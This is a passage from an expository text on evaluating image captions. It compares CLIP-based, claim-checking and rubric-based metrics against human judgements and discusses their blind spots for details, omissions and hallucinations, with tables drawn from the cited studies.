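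In another test, CLIPScore picked the better of two human-written captions 99.3% of the time when one of them was wrong for the image. When both captions were written for the image by captioning systems, it matched the human choice only 70.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues showed that recent metrics also get most of their agreement with human ratings from rejecting captions that don't belong to the image.

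### Why details make so little difference

Suppose the frisbee photograph is in a batch with pictures of a train, a plate of pasta and thousands of other things. To use invented numbers, suppose also that its own caption has a cosine of 0.30, all the others have 0.10, and $s$ is 100. Each wrong caption then adds only $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, relative to the right one, and the loss is practically zero. The batch is unlikely to contain a second caption that differs only in the colour of the shirt, so the loss would be just as low if "red shirt" and "blue shirt" gave the same cosine, and training does little to separate them.

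The same applies to counts and who does what to whom. A batch of random captions rarely contains both "a woman throws a frisbee to a dog" and "a dog throws a frisbee to a woman", so the words "woman", "frisbee" and "dog" are enough to find the right picture. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) cites earlier findings that many CLIP-based metrics treat a caption as a "bag of words", and that repeating keywords can raise the caption's score.

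CLIP's design also limits what it can compare. The version used in CLIPScore shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 49 patches, so a shirt may fill only one of them. It also cuts off any text after 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The DOCCI descriptions average 136 words, so CLIP drops more than 40% of a typical one.

### Tests that change one detail

Researchers can measure this weakness by swapping a word in a true caption to make one detail false, then checking whether the metric scores the true version higher. Random guessing would pick the true caption half the time.

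Such tests are older than CLIP. Hodosh and Hockenmaier built several from Flickr30k captions in *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks* (2016). In one, they swapped two people, so that "a man holding and kissing a crying little boy on the cheek" became a boy holding and kissing a man. In another, they changed the scene, for example from a beach to frozen tundra. In a third, the false caption was a real caption of another picture with the same kind of scene.

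They tested a captioner of the same design as Google's, along with models that placed images and captions in a shared space, as CLIP later did. For comparison, they included a simple language model that only knew which words tend to follow each other and never received the image:

| Model | People swapped (% right) | Scene replaced (% right) | Caption from a similar scene (% right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
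| Language model without the image | 69.8 | 77.5 | 47.9 |
| Captioner | 69.3 | 85.2 | 54.7 |
| Shared space, word order ignored | 50.0 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Shared space, word order available | 52.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 |

The shared-space models were good at finding the caption that belonged to the picture, but they scored close to chance on who was holding whom. Giving them the word order barely helped. The captioner scored higher than they did when the captions differed only in which person did what, but it did no better than the language model, which didn't see the image. Both could get 69% because men carry children more often than children carry men.

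Hodosh and Hockenmaier also paired a short, true phrase describing the scene with a full sentence that mentioned the same kind of scene but was otherwise wrong. The shared-space models chose the true phrase only 58% to 76% of the time. A metric with this weakness can give a caption a higher score for adding false details.

FOIL-COCO, the collection of MSCOCO captions in which Shekhar and colleagues replaced one noun, is harder in one respect, because a model has to judge a single caption without seeing the true version next to it. The best of the 2017 models was right 64% of the time, but it was strongly biased towards accepting captions. It accepted 92% of the true ones and recognised only 36% of the false ones. A model that never received the image was still right 56% of the time overall, while the majority verdicts of three people were right 93% of the time. Even when Shekhar and colleagues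 pointed out the wrong word, the two question-answering models they tested supplied the right one less than 5% of the time. The models also made more mistakes when the original noun and its replacement were close in meaning, like "dog" and "cat".

By 2021, the object swaps had become much easier to detect. CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87% of FOIL-COCO pairs, although comparing two captions is easier than judging one alone. CIDEr did slightly better with four reference captions (91%) and slightly worse with one (83%).

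Results were far worse on real model mistakes. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) collected a vision model's wrong answers to questions about photographs. A language model turned each question into two sentences, one with the wrong answer and one with the right one. This produced 38,383 pairs, such as two sentences that give different colours for the same grass. They tested CLIPScore and two successors: PAC-S, a version of CLIP with further training on selected image-text pairs, and UMIC, which uses a different model trained to tell human captions from altered ones.

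All three metrics failed to score the true sentence higher in about 46% of the pairs. A metric that detected the error in 7% of the pairs and scored the rest at random would do as well. People chose the wrong sentence in 15% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. An expert checked 100 "wrong" answers and found that 10 were right, so some of the labels are faulty. Faulty labels can't explain much of the metrics' failure rate, because a metric that scored those pairs at random would still fail on half of them.

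CLIPScore probably did so much better on FOIL-COCO because swapping an object changes the kind of content that CLIP's training task depends on. The 2023 pairs also contain wrong colours, numbers, brands and times, and another vision model had already got each of them wrong. In long captions, too, models find planted errors more easily than real ones.

Further experiments by Ahmadi and Agrawal show that naming visible objects can raise the scores even when the sentence is wrong. For a picture with a giraffe on brown grass, CLIPScore gave 0.41 to "The color of the grass is brown" and 0.74 to "The color of the grass is giraffe". Across almost 24,000 sets of sentences, both CLIPScore and PAC-S gave a higher average score when the name of a visible object replaced the true answer. Sentences naming three visible objects also scored higher than those naming two, which scored higher than those naming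 one.

All three metrics also handled negation poorly, scoring a negated, false sentence above the true one more than 41% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words of a true sentence, CLIPScore failed to rank the original first in 34% of cases and PAC-S in 43%, but UMIC in only 9%. UMIC's training with altered captions may explain why it did better on word order, but that training didn't help with the wrong answers.

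### Ten changes that should lower a score

In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues applied a wider range of changes to 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia. Each of the ten changes makes a description worse, so a sound metric should always score the changed version lower. None of the metrics they tested passed all ten checks.

They compared two kinds of metric in more detail. The first is a CLIP-based score, adapted to take the surrounding article into account. The second, called Frozen, uses the probability that a language model assigns to the description, given the image and the article. The researchers then trained both further on the altered descriptions and on human ratings. These are the percentages of changed descriptions that received a lower score, as they should:

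| Change | CLIP-based | CLIP-based, further training | Frozen | Frozen, further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of another image | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Words shuffled | 67.6 | 91.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Colours, clothing or ages changed | 89.3 | 89.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Names or dates changed | 76.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Description repeated word for word | 65.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
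| Article replaced by another | 43.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 65.9 |

The two metrics have nearly opposite weaknesses. Frozen always detects shuffled words because they make an improbable sentence, but it also scores every description higher when the text is repeated, because the second copy is easy to predict. It has the same language prior that leads captioners to mention forks that aren't in the image. The CLIP-based score is better at checking whether a description matches the image but worse at checking whether the text makes sense.

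Further training taught the CLIP-based score to penalise repetition, but it made no difference to changed colours, clothing and ages, the errors most like those in real captions. The score's correlation with human ratings also fell from 0.36 to 0.30. (The percentages come from about 40 descriptions, and fewer in some rows, so a difference of three or four points can be a single description.)

### Which errors newer scores catch

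BEiTScore, published in May 2026, processes the image and caption together in one network, so it can relate individual words to individual parts of the image. CLIP compresses the two separately and compares them only at the end. Gomes and colleagues started with a model that could already answer questions about images. They trained it first to distinguish true captions from versions with wrong objects, attributes, actions, positions, roles or counts, and then on human ratings.

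They compared it with CLIPScore and with VQAScore, a much larger model that asks whether the image shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often each metric scored the true caption higher on two collections of short captions, SugarCrepe and VALSE:

| Error in the false caption | CLIPScore (%) | VQAScore (%) | BEiTScore, larger version (%) |
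| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object replaced | 93.6 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| Attribute replaced | 82.6 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 68.0 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.1 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| Wrong spatial relation | 60.6 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| Wrong number | 64.2 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| Doer and receiver of an action swapped | 59.8 | 82.3 | 93.9 |

CLIPScore already detected wrong objects easily. The newer metrics also catch most swapped attributes and swapped roles, which CLIPScore often missed. They are still less reliable on numbers and spatial relations, where BEiTScore gives the false caption the higher score in about one pair in seven.

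Metrics still fall well short of people on harder tests such as Winoground. Each Winoground set has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a metric must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. CLIPScore did this for 8.5% of the sets, below the 16.7% expected from random scores. BEiTScore reached 34.5%, VQAScore 44.8% and people 85.5%.

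*VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) is a more recent comparison that included the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 58.5% on Winoground when it judged each caption as a whole, and 80% when it first split the caption into claims. On CountBench, a counting test, it was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 30.7% for CLIPScore and 31.7% for VQAScore. So VQAScore's 83% on wrong numbers in the table doesn't mean that it can count, because choosing the better of two captions is much easier than finding the right number.

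Gomes and colleagues built a test for long captions that pairs true captions with false ones. Most of the errors come after the 77th token, and CLIPScore got 0% on these because it ignores the text that differs and gives both captions the same score. BEiTScore chose the true caption in 90.7% of the pairs. It was most accurate when the false caption had a wrong object or attribute (97%) and least accurate when it swapped roles (82%).

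In practice, someone with a single caption has no true version to compare it with, so they have to decide whether its score is high enough. The relevant measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a true caption scores higher than a false one, usually of a different image. On the same long captions, BEiTScore's AUC was only 68.5%, and VQAScore's was 72.1%. The score depends so much on the image and the rest of the caption that no cut-off would reliably separate captions with an error from those without. Language models planted all the errors in this test, so the results could be lower on captioners' own mistakes.

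Removing the first stage of training lowered BEiTScore's accuracy on the long captions from 90.7% to 73.7%, but lowered its agreement with the Flickr8k expert ratings (tau) only from 0.60 to 0.58. A developer who looked only at agreement with human ratings would have missed most of BEiTScore's progress and might have left out the stage that taught it to detect errors.

### Bias towards typical content

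A metric can also systematically favour the wrong answer. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by pairing each text with two generated images. One text describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The first image shows a cockroach and gets the branch right, while the second shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Both animals fit the text, so the cockroach image is the correct match because of the branch.

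The researchers built 45,400 such pairs and had people judge 900 of them. The percentages show how often each metric, or the majority of people, chose the correct image:

| | Animals (%) | People (%) | Objects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |

CLIPScore was right only 25% of the time, which means that the more typical animal raised the score, since missing the branch alone would have left it right about half the time. The pairs about people use social stereotypes instead of typical members of a category, so "typical" there means common in the training data. VQAScore and GPT-5 performed close to chance, perhaps because they detected some of the wrong details but favored the typical image in other cases.

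Roy and colleagues trained their own metric on similar pairs, and it chose the correct image more than 90% of the time in all three groups. This shows that training can remove the bias on this kind of test, but the metric's choices still agreed only weakly with people's after correction for chance.

These experiments compare images for one text, whereas caption evaluation compares texts for one image. If the same bias affects comparisons between texts, it would favour the errors that language priors produce, such as mentioning an absent fork next to a plate of food. Ahmadi and Agrawal's example of brown grass fits this, because CLIPScore rated "green, white" above "brown". In their larger set of sentences, however, the true answer scored higher on average than a plausible wrong one.

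## Checking a description claim by claim

CLIP and its successors give a whole caption one score, so a 0.75 for the frisbee caption doesn't show that the colour of the shirt is wrong. Claim checking assesses each statement separately before calculating a score. SPICE compared separate statements in 2016, but it relied on a grammar parser and on reference captions. With language models, researchers can do the same for long descriptions and check them against the image itself.

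### Split, check and add up

A language model first splits the caption into claims. Then a model checks each claim against either the image or a description the researchers trust. Finally, a program combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is the share of true claims, which is 6/7 for the frisbee caption.

The instructions can be very simple. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), which uses such checks as a training reward, has one prompt for splitting the caption into single statements without adding anything, and another for judging whether each statement is true or false "based solely on what you can see in the image".

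Splitting a caption into claims can introduce errors. If a picture shows two women, the claim "the woman is wearing a hat" doesn't specify which woman the caption meant, and a checker may accept it because the other one has a hat. The model doing the splitting can also drop a claim, which then goes unchecked, or turn "possibly a frisbee" into a definite statement. For their work on the VISEXMEM metric, Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split 600 texts, half of them photo captions and half prompts for generated images, into 8,735 claims. Annotators judged 93% of the claims reasonable as written, meaning clear, not redundant, and in no need of further splitting or merging.

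Checking single claims is difficult even for people. Seven annotators rated the same 460 claims on a scale from "not supported" to "fully supported". Their agreement, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, slightly lower than the 0.60 for their ratings of whole texts. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on single claims had a rank correlation of 0.65 with people's, compared with 0.42 for VQAScore and almost zero for CLIPScore.

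The last step requires deciding how much each claim matters. A plain average gives an error about a dog the same weight as an error about a shoelace, and a captioner can dilute one serious error by adding a dozen safe claims.

Splitting a description into claims seems to help overall. Roy and colleagues had the same models judge texts as a whole and then claim by claim. Judging claim by claim raised the average over eight benchmarks by 3.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 5 for two small Qwen models, though GPT-5.6 Sol got slightly worse at counting. It also raised the cost from about $150 to about $650. Several of those benchmarks test whether generated images match their prompts, so the gain for captions is less certain. On the 600 texts, GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with people's overall ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.67.

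### From 80 objects to any object

CHAIR finds invented objects only if they are among the 80 types on its list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) has no fixed list. It uses a language model to pick out the objects in the caption and in the reference captions, including descriptions such as "purple shirt". The model skips words like "background" and marks uncertain objects so that the caption isn't penalized for a cautious guess. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image.

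Without a list of synonyms, the metric needs another way to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. ALOHa turns each phrase into a list of numbers and measures how similar every caption object is to every reference object. It then pairs them off one to one, using a standard algorithm (the Hungarian method) to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. If $C$ is the set of objects in the caption, $m(c)$ the partner of object $c$ and $s$ their similarity, then

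$$\text{ALOHa}=\min_{c\in C}\, s\big(c,m(c)\big)$$

Suppose the references mention a woman, a frisbee and a dog, and the caption mentions a woman, a frisbee and a cat. The woman and the frisbee match perfectly, so the cat is paired with the dog. The caption's score is the lowest similarity of any pair, so if the cat and dog have a similarity of 0.6, the caption scores 0.6. If the caption mentioned a piano instead of a cat, the score might drop to 0.1. Petryk and colleagues use the minimum because they don't think several correct objects should make up for an invented one.

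This kind of matching scores errors too highly when they are close in meaning to the correct detail. In one of their examples, the caption mentions an electric guitar where the reference has an acoustic one, and the pair still gets a high similarity score. A caption that calls a blue shirt red might well score high too.

The main test was how often each metric pointed to something that really was an error, in captions that contained one:

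| Captions | CHAIR (%) | ALOHa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAT, MSCOCO captions checked by experts | 6.7 | 20.3 |
| nocaps captions with one object replaced | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| FOIL-COCO, MSCOCO captions with one object replaced | 79.0 | 40.0 |

Petryk and colleagues summarise the first two rows as 13.6% and 30.8% more hallucinated objects found, but these are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, ALOHa located about three times as many errors as CHAIR. It still failed on four out of five HAT captions, partly because HAT includes wrong verbs and relations, which ALOHa doesn't check. CHAIR does better on FOIL-COCO because the replaced nouns come from its own list.

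### Checking facts against the picture

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, had already gone beyond objects to colours, numbers and relations. Their metric needs no reference captions. ChatGPT first separates the parts of a text that describe the picture from those that interpret it, which it did correctly 91% of the time, and then splits the descriptive parts into facts. A vision model accepts or rejects each fact. With $n$ facts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and an image $I$, the score is the share accepted:

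$$\text{FaithScore}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(e_i,I),\qquad s=1\text{ if the model accepts the fact, otherwise }0$$

The best of the vision models they tested, LLaVA-1.5, gave the right verdict on 85% of the facts. That sounds adequate, but it distorts the score quite a lot. If $p$ is the true share of correct facts and the checker is right with probability $a$ on true and false facts alike, the measured share is

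$$a\,p+(1-a)(1-p)$$

With $a=0.85$, a captioner that gets 95% of its claims right scores 81.5%, and one that gets 85% right scores 74.5%. The order is correct, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. The individual verdicts are less reliable than the ranking, since the checker rejects 18.5% of the first captioner's claims and fewer than a quarter of those are false. Someone who used the rejected claims as a list of corrections would mostly be changing true statements.

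The assumption of equal accuracy is probably too optimistic, because models tend to miss one another's plausible errors, as they did in DetailVerifyBench. Such a checker accepts many of the false claims and can make a captioner look better than it is.

FaithScore agreed with human ratings much better than older metrics did. Its Kendall's tau was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for SPICE and 0.15 for CHAIR. I would discount this result somewhat.

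The annotators marked each fact as true or false, and Jing and colleagues converted the share of false facts into a rating from 1 to 5. The human standard therefore had the same form as the metric. In a later test with different ratings, FaithScore's tau was 0.16.

### Counting what a caption leaves out

The caption "There is a woman" gets a perfect FaithScore if the picture shows a woman. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their metric ignores omissions and suggest reporting the average text length alongside the score. But length is a poor measure of omissions, since filler also adds words. To count omissions, a metric needs a list of what the caption should have mentioned, and in practice that list comes from a detailed reference description.

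CAPTURE, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the caption with the reference much as SPICE does. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) argue that CAPTURE loses track of which object a detail belongs to. One of their examples is a painting of three figures in which the man on the right pours water. CAPTURE scored a description with the central figure pouring the water higher than one that correctly had the man on the right pouring it.

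Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, combined a reference with a check of the image. Their metric, DCScore, uses a language model to split the caption into a set of claims $P$, while human experts split the reference into a set of facts $O$. The language model finds the overlap $Q$ between the two sets. GPT-4o then checks every claim against the image, which gives the set of true claims $P_{\text{true}}$. Precision and recall are

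$$s_p=\frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|},\qquad s_r=\frac{|Q|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}{|O|+|P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}$$

Suppose the reference contains ten facts and a caption makes eight claims. Seven of the claims are true, and five of those seven are in the reference. Precision is 7/8, or 88%. Recall counts the two extra true claims as if they were in the reference, which gives (5 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 58%, instead of 5/10, or 50%. The caption therefore gets credit for true details that the reference's writer missed.

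A captioner can also raise its recall under this formula by adding trivial claims. If it adds ten more that are true, recall rises to (5 + 12)/(10 + 12), or 77%, even though the caption still omits the same five facts. Lu and colleagues measured a recall of 60% for GPT-5.4 on DecapBench, the benchmark built on DCScore. If they kept this formula, the model covered less than 60% of the reference facts.

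On 500 captions that people had rated, DCScore reached a tau of 0.53, compared with 0.28 for CAPTURE and 0.16 for FaithScore. (The paper gives the number of raters as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder.) DCScore's tau fell to 0.44 when the references were short, MSCOCO-style captions, but references written by GPT-4o did almost as well as human ones.

PoSh, a metric by Ananthram and colleagues, tries to identify which mentions refer to the same object and find a name that distinguishes that object from the others, such as "woman in white". A language model then rates how clearly each element of the caption appears in the reference, which gives a score for mistakes. It also rates how clearly each element of the reference appears in the caption, which gives a score for omissions.

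PoSh never uses the image, so it counts a true detail as a mistake if the reference doesn't mention it. Long references limit the damage. Ananthram and colleagues used descriptions of artworks from the US National Gallery of Art, which experts had written for accessibility and which average 251 words. Art history students compared descriptions of 100 works by four models, and the table shows how well each metric agreed with them (Kendall's tau):

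| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPICE | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| CAPTURE | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| DCScore | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, given the reference but no image | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| PoSh | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

DCScore, which checks the image, does well on mistakes but comes last on omissions. Ananthram and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o not extracting all the details. DCScore's credit for extra claims may also contribute, because the students judged omissions against the reference.

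The students agreed only moderately with each other, so no metric could have come close to 1 here. A bigger problem is that PoSh was poor at finding the mistakes in a description. It got an F1 of 0.58 for marking the wrong words, compared with 0.50 for random marking. It did better at marking what was missing (0.68). As with FaithScore, the overall score can be useful even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. PoSh takes about two seconds per description, compared with 25 for DCScore and 18 minutes for the students marking by hand.

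### A gate for essential facts

All of these metrics except ALOHa average over claims. PerceptionRubrics, which Wei and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, sets the score to zero if a caption fails on any essential fact. They argue that people don't experience errors as averages, because one wrong digit in a financial table can make the whole description useless.

The benchmark has 1,038 images, chosen for how much they contain, from crowded street scenes to charts, documents and screenshots. Each comes with about ten yes-or-no checks, 10,718 in all. Of these, 4,053 cover essential facts, and 6,665 cover details that models often get wrong. A language model reads the caption and decides which checks it passes. If $r_{m,1},\dots,r_{m,j}$ are the essential checks and $r_{e,1},\dots,r_{e,k}$ the detail checks, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

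$$G=\prod_{i=1}^{j} r_{m,i},\qquad S=G\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{e,i}$$

$G$ is the gate. It is 1 only if the caption passes every essential check, and the score $S$ is then the share of details it gets right. Here are two invented captions for an image with four essential checks and six detail checks:

| Caption | Essential checks passed | Detail checks passed | Average of all ten (%) | Gated score (%) |
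| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70 | 50 |

Averaging scores A higher than B, but gating reverses the order. If A's one failure was calling the dog a sheep, many readers would agree with gating. A mistake about the shirt being red would probably not trigger the gate, because the instructions for writing essential checks for natural scenes exclude colours unless a colour is needed to tell two similar objects apart. The frisbee caption would therefore lose credit for a detail at most.

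Wei and colleagues tested 25 models, including these:

| Model | Gated score (%) | Single essential checks passed (%) | Captions passing all essential checks (%) | Average share of details right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 70.07 | 95.6 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 69.88 | 95.5 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 69.02 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.81 | 93.6 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
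| GPT-5.5 | 55.23 | 93.2 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.59 | 70.0 | 32.3 | 35.7 |

These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, so 70% may no longer be the best score. Screenshots were harder than natural scenes for most models. For example, Seed-2.0-Lite scored 79% on natural scenes and 59% on screenshots.

Most of the difference between the third and fourth columns follows from multiplying probabilities. An image has 3.9 essential checks on average, so if Gemini-3.1-Pro passes each one independently with a probability of 95.7%, it should pass all of them for about 84% of the images. The actual figure is 84.5%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts 25% and the actual figure is 32%, so its failures cluster a little in the same images. Wei and colleagues call the difference a "reliability gap" and take it as a sign that models recognise fragments without a consistent grasp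 of the whole. The gap matters to anyone who needs a caption with all the essentials right, but it isn't evidence of a separate weakness.

### How much the 70% can tell us

The checks depend on the accuracy of the descriptions they come from, which models drafted. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Seed-1.8 each described an image, then criticised and rewrote one another's versions for up to two rounds. Wei and colleagues dropped every image on which the three didn't settle on the same description, and people checked the rest. This removes many errors, but it also excludes images on which the models disagreed, and an error that all three share can survive unless a person spots it. The people checking did find such errors, including a description that counted the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork.

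The four best models all come from Google and ByteDance, whose earlier models helped write the descriptions. That may have given them an advantage, or they may simply be better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also contributed, but this doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 much.

Wei and colleagues report no human baseline, so nobody knows whether 70% is worse than people would achieve. It might be better, because the trusted descriptions average 770 words, and someone writing a sensible paragraph about a crowded image would leave out many of the details the checks require.

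The evidence that the scores match human preferences is also limited. Wei and colleagues ranked five models by score and found the same order on Vision Arena, where people vote on models' answers about images. Two rankings of five models would match by chance only once in 120 times, so this is some evidence for the scores. But it doesn't support the gate in particular, because a plain average of all the checks, calculated from the published pass rates, gives the same order. The gate mainly widens the gaps between scores. Seed-2.0-Lite and GPT-4o would average about 89% and 49% without the gate, and they score 70% and 13% with it.

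Scores also depend on the judge model. GPT-OSS-120B, the standard judge, gave scores about six points lower than GPT-5.5 did, although both ranked three test models in the same order. Because the judge checks only the items on its list, a caption loses no points for hallucinations that the list doesn't cover and can score high despite them.

Whether one failure should lose a caption all credit depends on the use. That rule makes sense for someone copying figures from a chart, but someone searching old holiday photographs would rather have caption A than no caption. The gate builds in a decision about how much errors matter, and agreement with human votes can't show that the decision is right for every reader.

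### Why hallucinations and omissions need separate figures

The judge in PerceptionRubrics treats a missing fact the same as a false one. If a check requires a red car, both "a car" and "a blue car" fail. F1 can also hide the difference between omissions and errors. A caption with 90% precision and 50% recall gets an F1 of 64%, the same as one with 50% precision and 90% recall, even though the first leaves out half of what matters and half of the second's claims are false.

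An October 2026 study of video captions shows how much a single score can hide. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had annotators correct captions by six models for 196 short clips and label what was wrong. Each caption had a summary and a timeline of short passages. The annotators accepted 58.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries and 54.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's without changes, a difference small enough to be chance. The errors in the full captions were quite different:

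| Captions with at least one such error | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Important omission | 23.9 | 19.3 |
| Events wrongly divided or timed | 18.1 | 6.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B more often stated something false, while Gemini 3.1 Pro more often put events in the wrong place in the timeline. The difference in omissions is too small to rely on by itself, but the corrections also suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro left out more. It wrote the shortest captions, and 65% of the corrections to its timeline made the text longer, compared with 50% for Qwen3.8-27B. Captions for still images can't have timing errors, so only part of this contrast applies to them.

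Khedia and colleagues found no trade-off between leaving things out and inventing them, so one rate could not be used to estimate the other. Across the six models, the rates of omissions and factual errors in the timelines had a correlation of −0.02. However, six models are few, and only one annotator corrected each caption, with a reviewer checking the result.

Looking only at rejected passages can create an apparent trade-off between types of error. Among the timeline passages that annotators rejected, omissions and factual errors had a correlation of −0.52. But annotators rejected a passage only if it had some kind of error, so a rejected passage without an omission had to have a different kind of error. Across all 4,672 passages, the correlation was −0.01.

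## Human judgement and models that stand in for it

Developers test nearly every caption metric against human opinion, so a metric's reputation depends on how researchers collected that opinion. Researchers usually ask people to rate a caption on a scale, score it by detailed written rules, or choose the better of two captions. The method affects how good captioning models appear to be, and even whether they seem to describe images as well as people do.

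Berger and colleagues found human evaluation in only 94 of the 314 captioning papers they reviewed. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 included it, but the share has mostly fallen since. Only 19 of the 94 reported whether their results were statistically significant, and only six reported how well their annotators agreed, so for most of these studies readers can't tell whether a different group of people would have reached the same conclusions.

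### Rating scales

On a rating scale, raters give each caption a single number, often from 1 to 5. This is quick, and researchers can average the answers, but raters have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean, so two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. One might give the frisbee caption a 4 because six of its seven claims are true, while another gives it a 2 because it describes the shirt incorrectly.

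Long captions are harder for people to score consistently. When preparing CapArena, Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to score descriptions from 1 to 5. Most descriptions covered the main content of the image, so the annotators struggled to assign exact grades and often disagreed, and the researchers abandoned the scale.

In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) kept a five-point scale and gave annotators detailed guidelines. They collected 32,246 judgements of long captions from 1,020 people, who rated descriptiveness (how thoroughly the caption covers the image), relevance (whether its objects, attributes and relations are right) and fluency. Six other people then rated the test captions. The average Kendall's tau between their ratings and the collected ones was roughly 0.5 for descriptiveness and relevance, and only about 0.24 for fluency. One person's rating of a long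 caption is therefore a fairly weak guide to other people's ratings.

A single rating also mixes accuracy with taste. Berger and colleagues describe a caption that correctly mentions a blanket missing from all the reference captions. It scored low on a metric that relied mainly on the references and high on one that compared it with the image. People tend to give such captions a middling rating, because the text is accurate but doesn't describe what they would have described. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell this caption from one with a small error.

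### Written rubrics

A rubric is a set of rules for what raters count and how much they deduct. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduces one for short captions, called THumB. Raters give a caption one score from 1 to 5 for precision and another for recall. The total is the average of the two, minus penalties for bad grammar, wordiness and inappropriate remarks about people's looks.

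The scoring rules avoid penalizing a caption twice for one mistake. If a caption calls an otter a dog, it loses points for precision, but raters imagine it with the right animal before they score recall. So "a dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 for precision and 5 for recall, while "there is something on something" gets 5 and 1. Their overall scores are 4 and 3, so the caption with the wrong animal ranks above the one with no errors.

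Most readers would probably agree with that order, but it reflects a decision about how much errors matter compared with omissions. Because the two scores are separate, someone with other needs can weight them differently. The rubric makes the decision visible but can't show that it was right. Raters who apply the same rules will agree even if the rules suit few readers.

Kasai and colleagues applied THumB to 500 MSCOCO images, each with one human caption and captions from four systems. They shuffled the captions so that raters didn't know who or what had written them:

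| Captions | Precision | Recall | THumB total | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

Raters scored the human captions highest on both precision and recall. CIDEr ranked the four systems in the same order as the raters did, but it scored the human captions almost the same as the weakest system's. On the public MSCOCO leaderboard, which also ranks by CIDEr, human captions ranked 250th. Kasai and colleagues concluded that leaderboards underrated human captions, and that claims of superhuman captioning on MSCOCO were doubtful.

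One example is a photograph of a broken fire hydrant. A system's caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", was true and earned a CIDEr score of 205. The human caption also mentioned that the hydrant was broken and that the water was creating a rainbow. It got full marks for recall, compared with 3 for the system's caption, but its CIDEr score was only 121. The systems did particularly badly on unusual scenes. For a photograph of a boy wearing a tie but no shirt, three of the four systems described him as wearing a shirt.

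Kasai and colleagues stress that the systems fell short mainly in recall. But VinVL-large trailed human captions by 0.38 points in recall and 0.28 in precision, so errors also accounted for a good part of its deficit.

Four of the paper's authors rated the captions. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, but these figures are less impressive than they look because the second rater checked and corrected the first rater's scores instead of scoring independently. The captioners are from 2021 or earlier, so the results can't show how people compare with current models. They do show that a captioner can score 30 CIDEr points higher than people and still write worse captions.

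The same ratings help explain CLIPScore's weakness with details. It correlated at 0.28 with the raters' recall scores but at only 0.17 with their precision scores. It is better at measuring whether a caption covers the scene than at detecting whether something in the caption is false.

### What Microsoft measured in 2020

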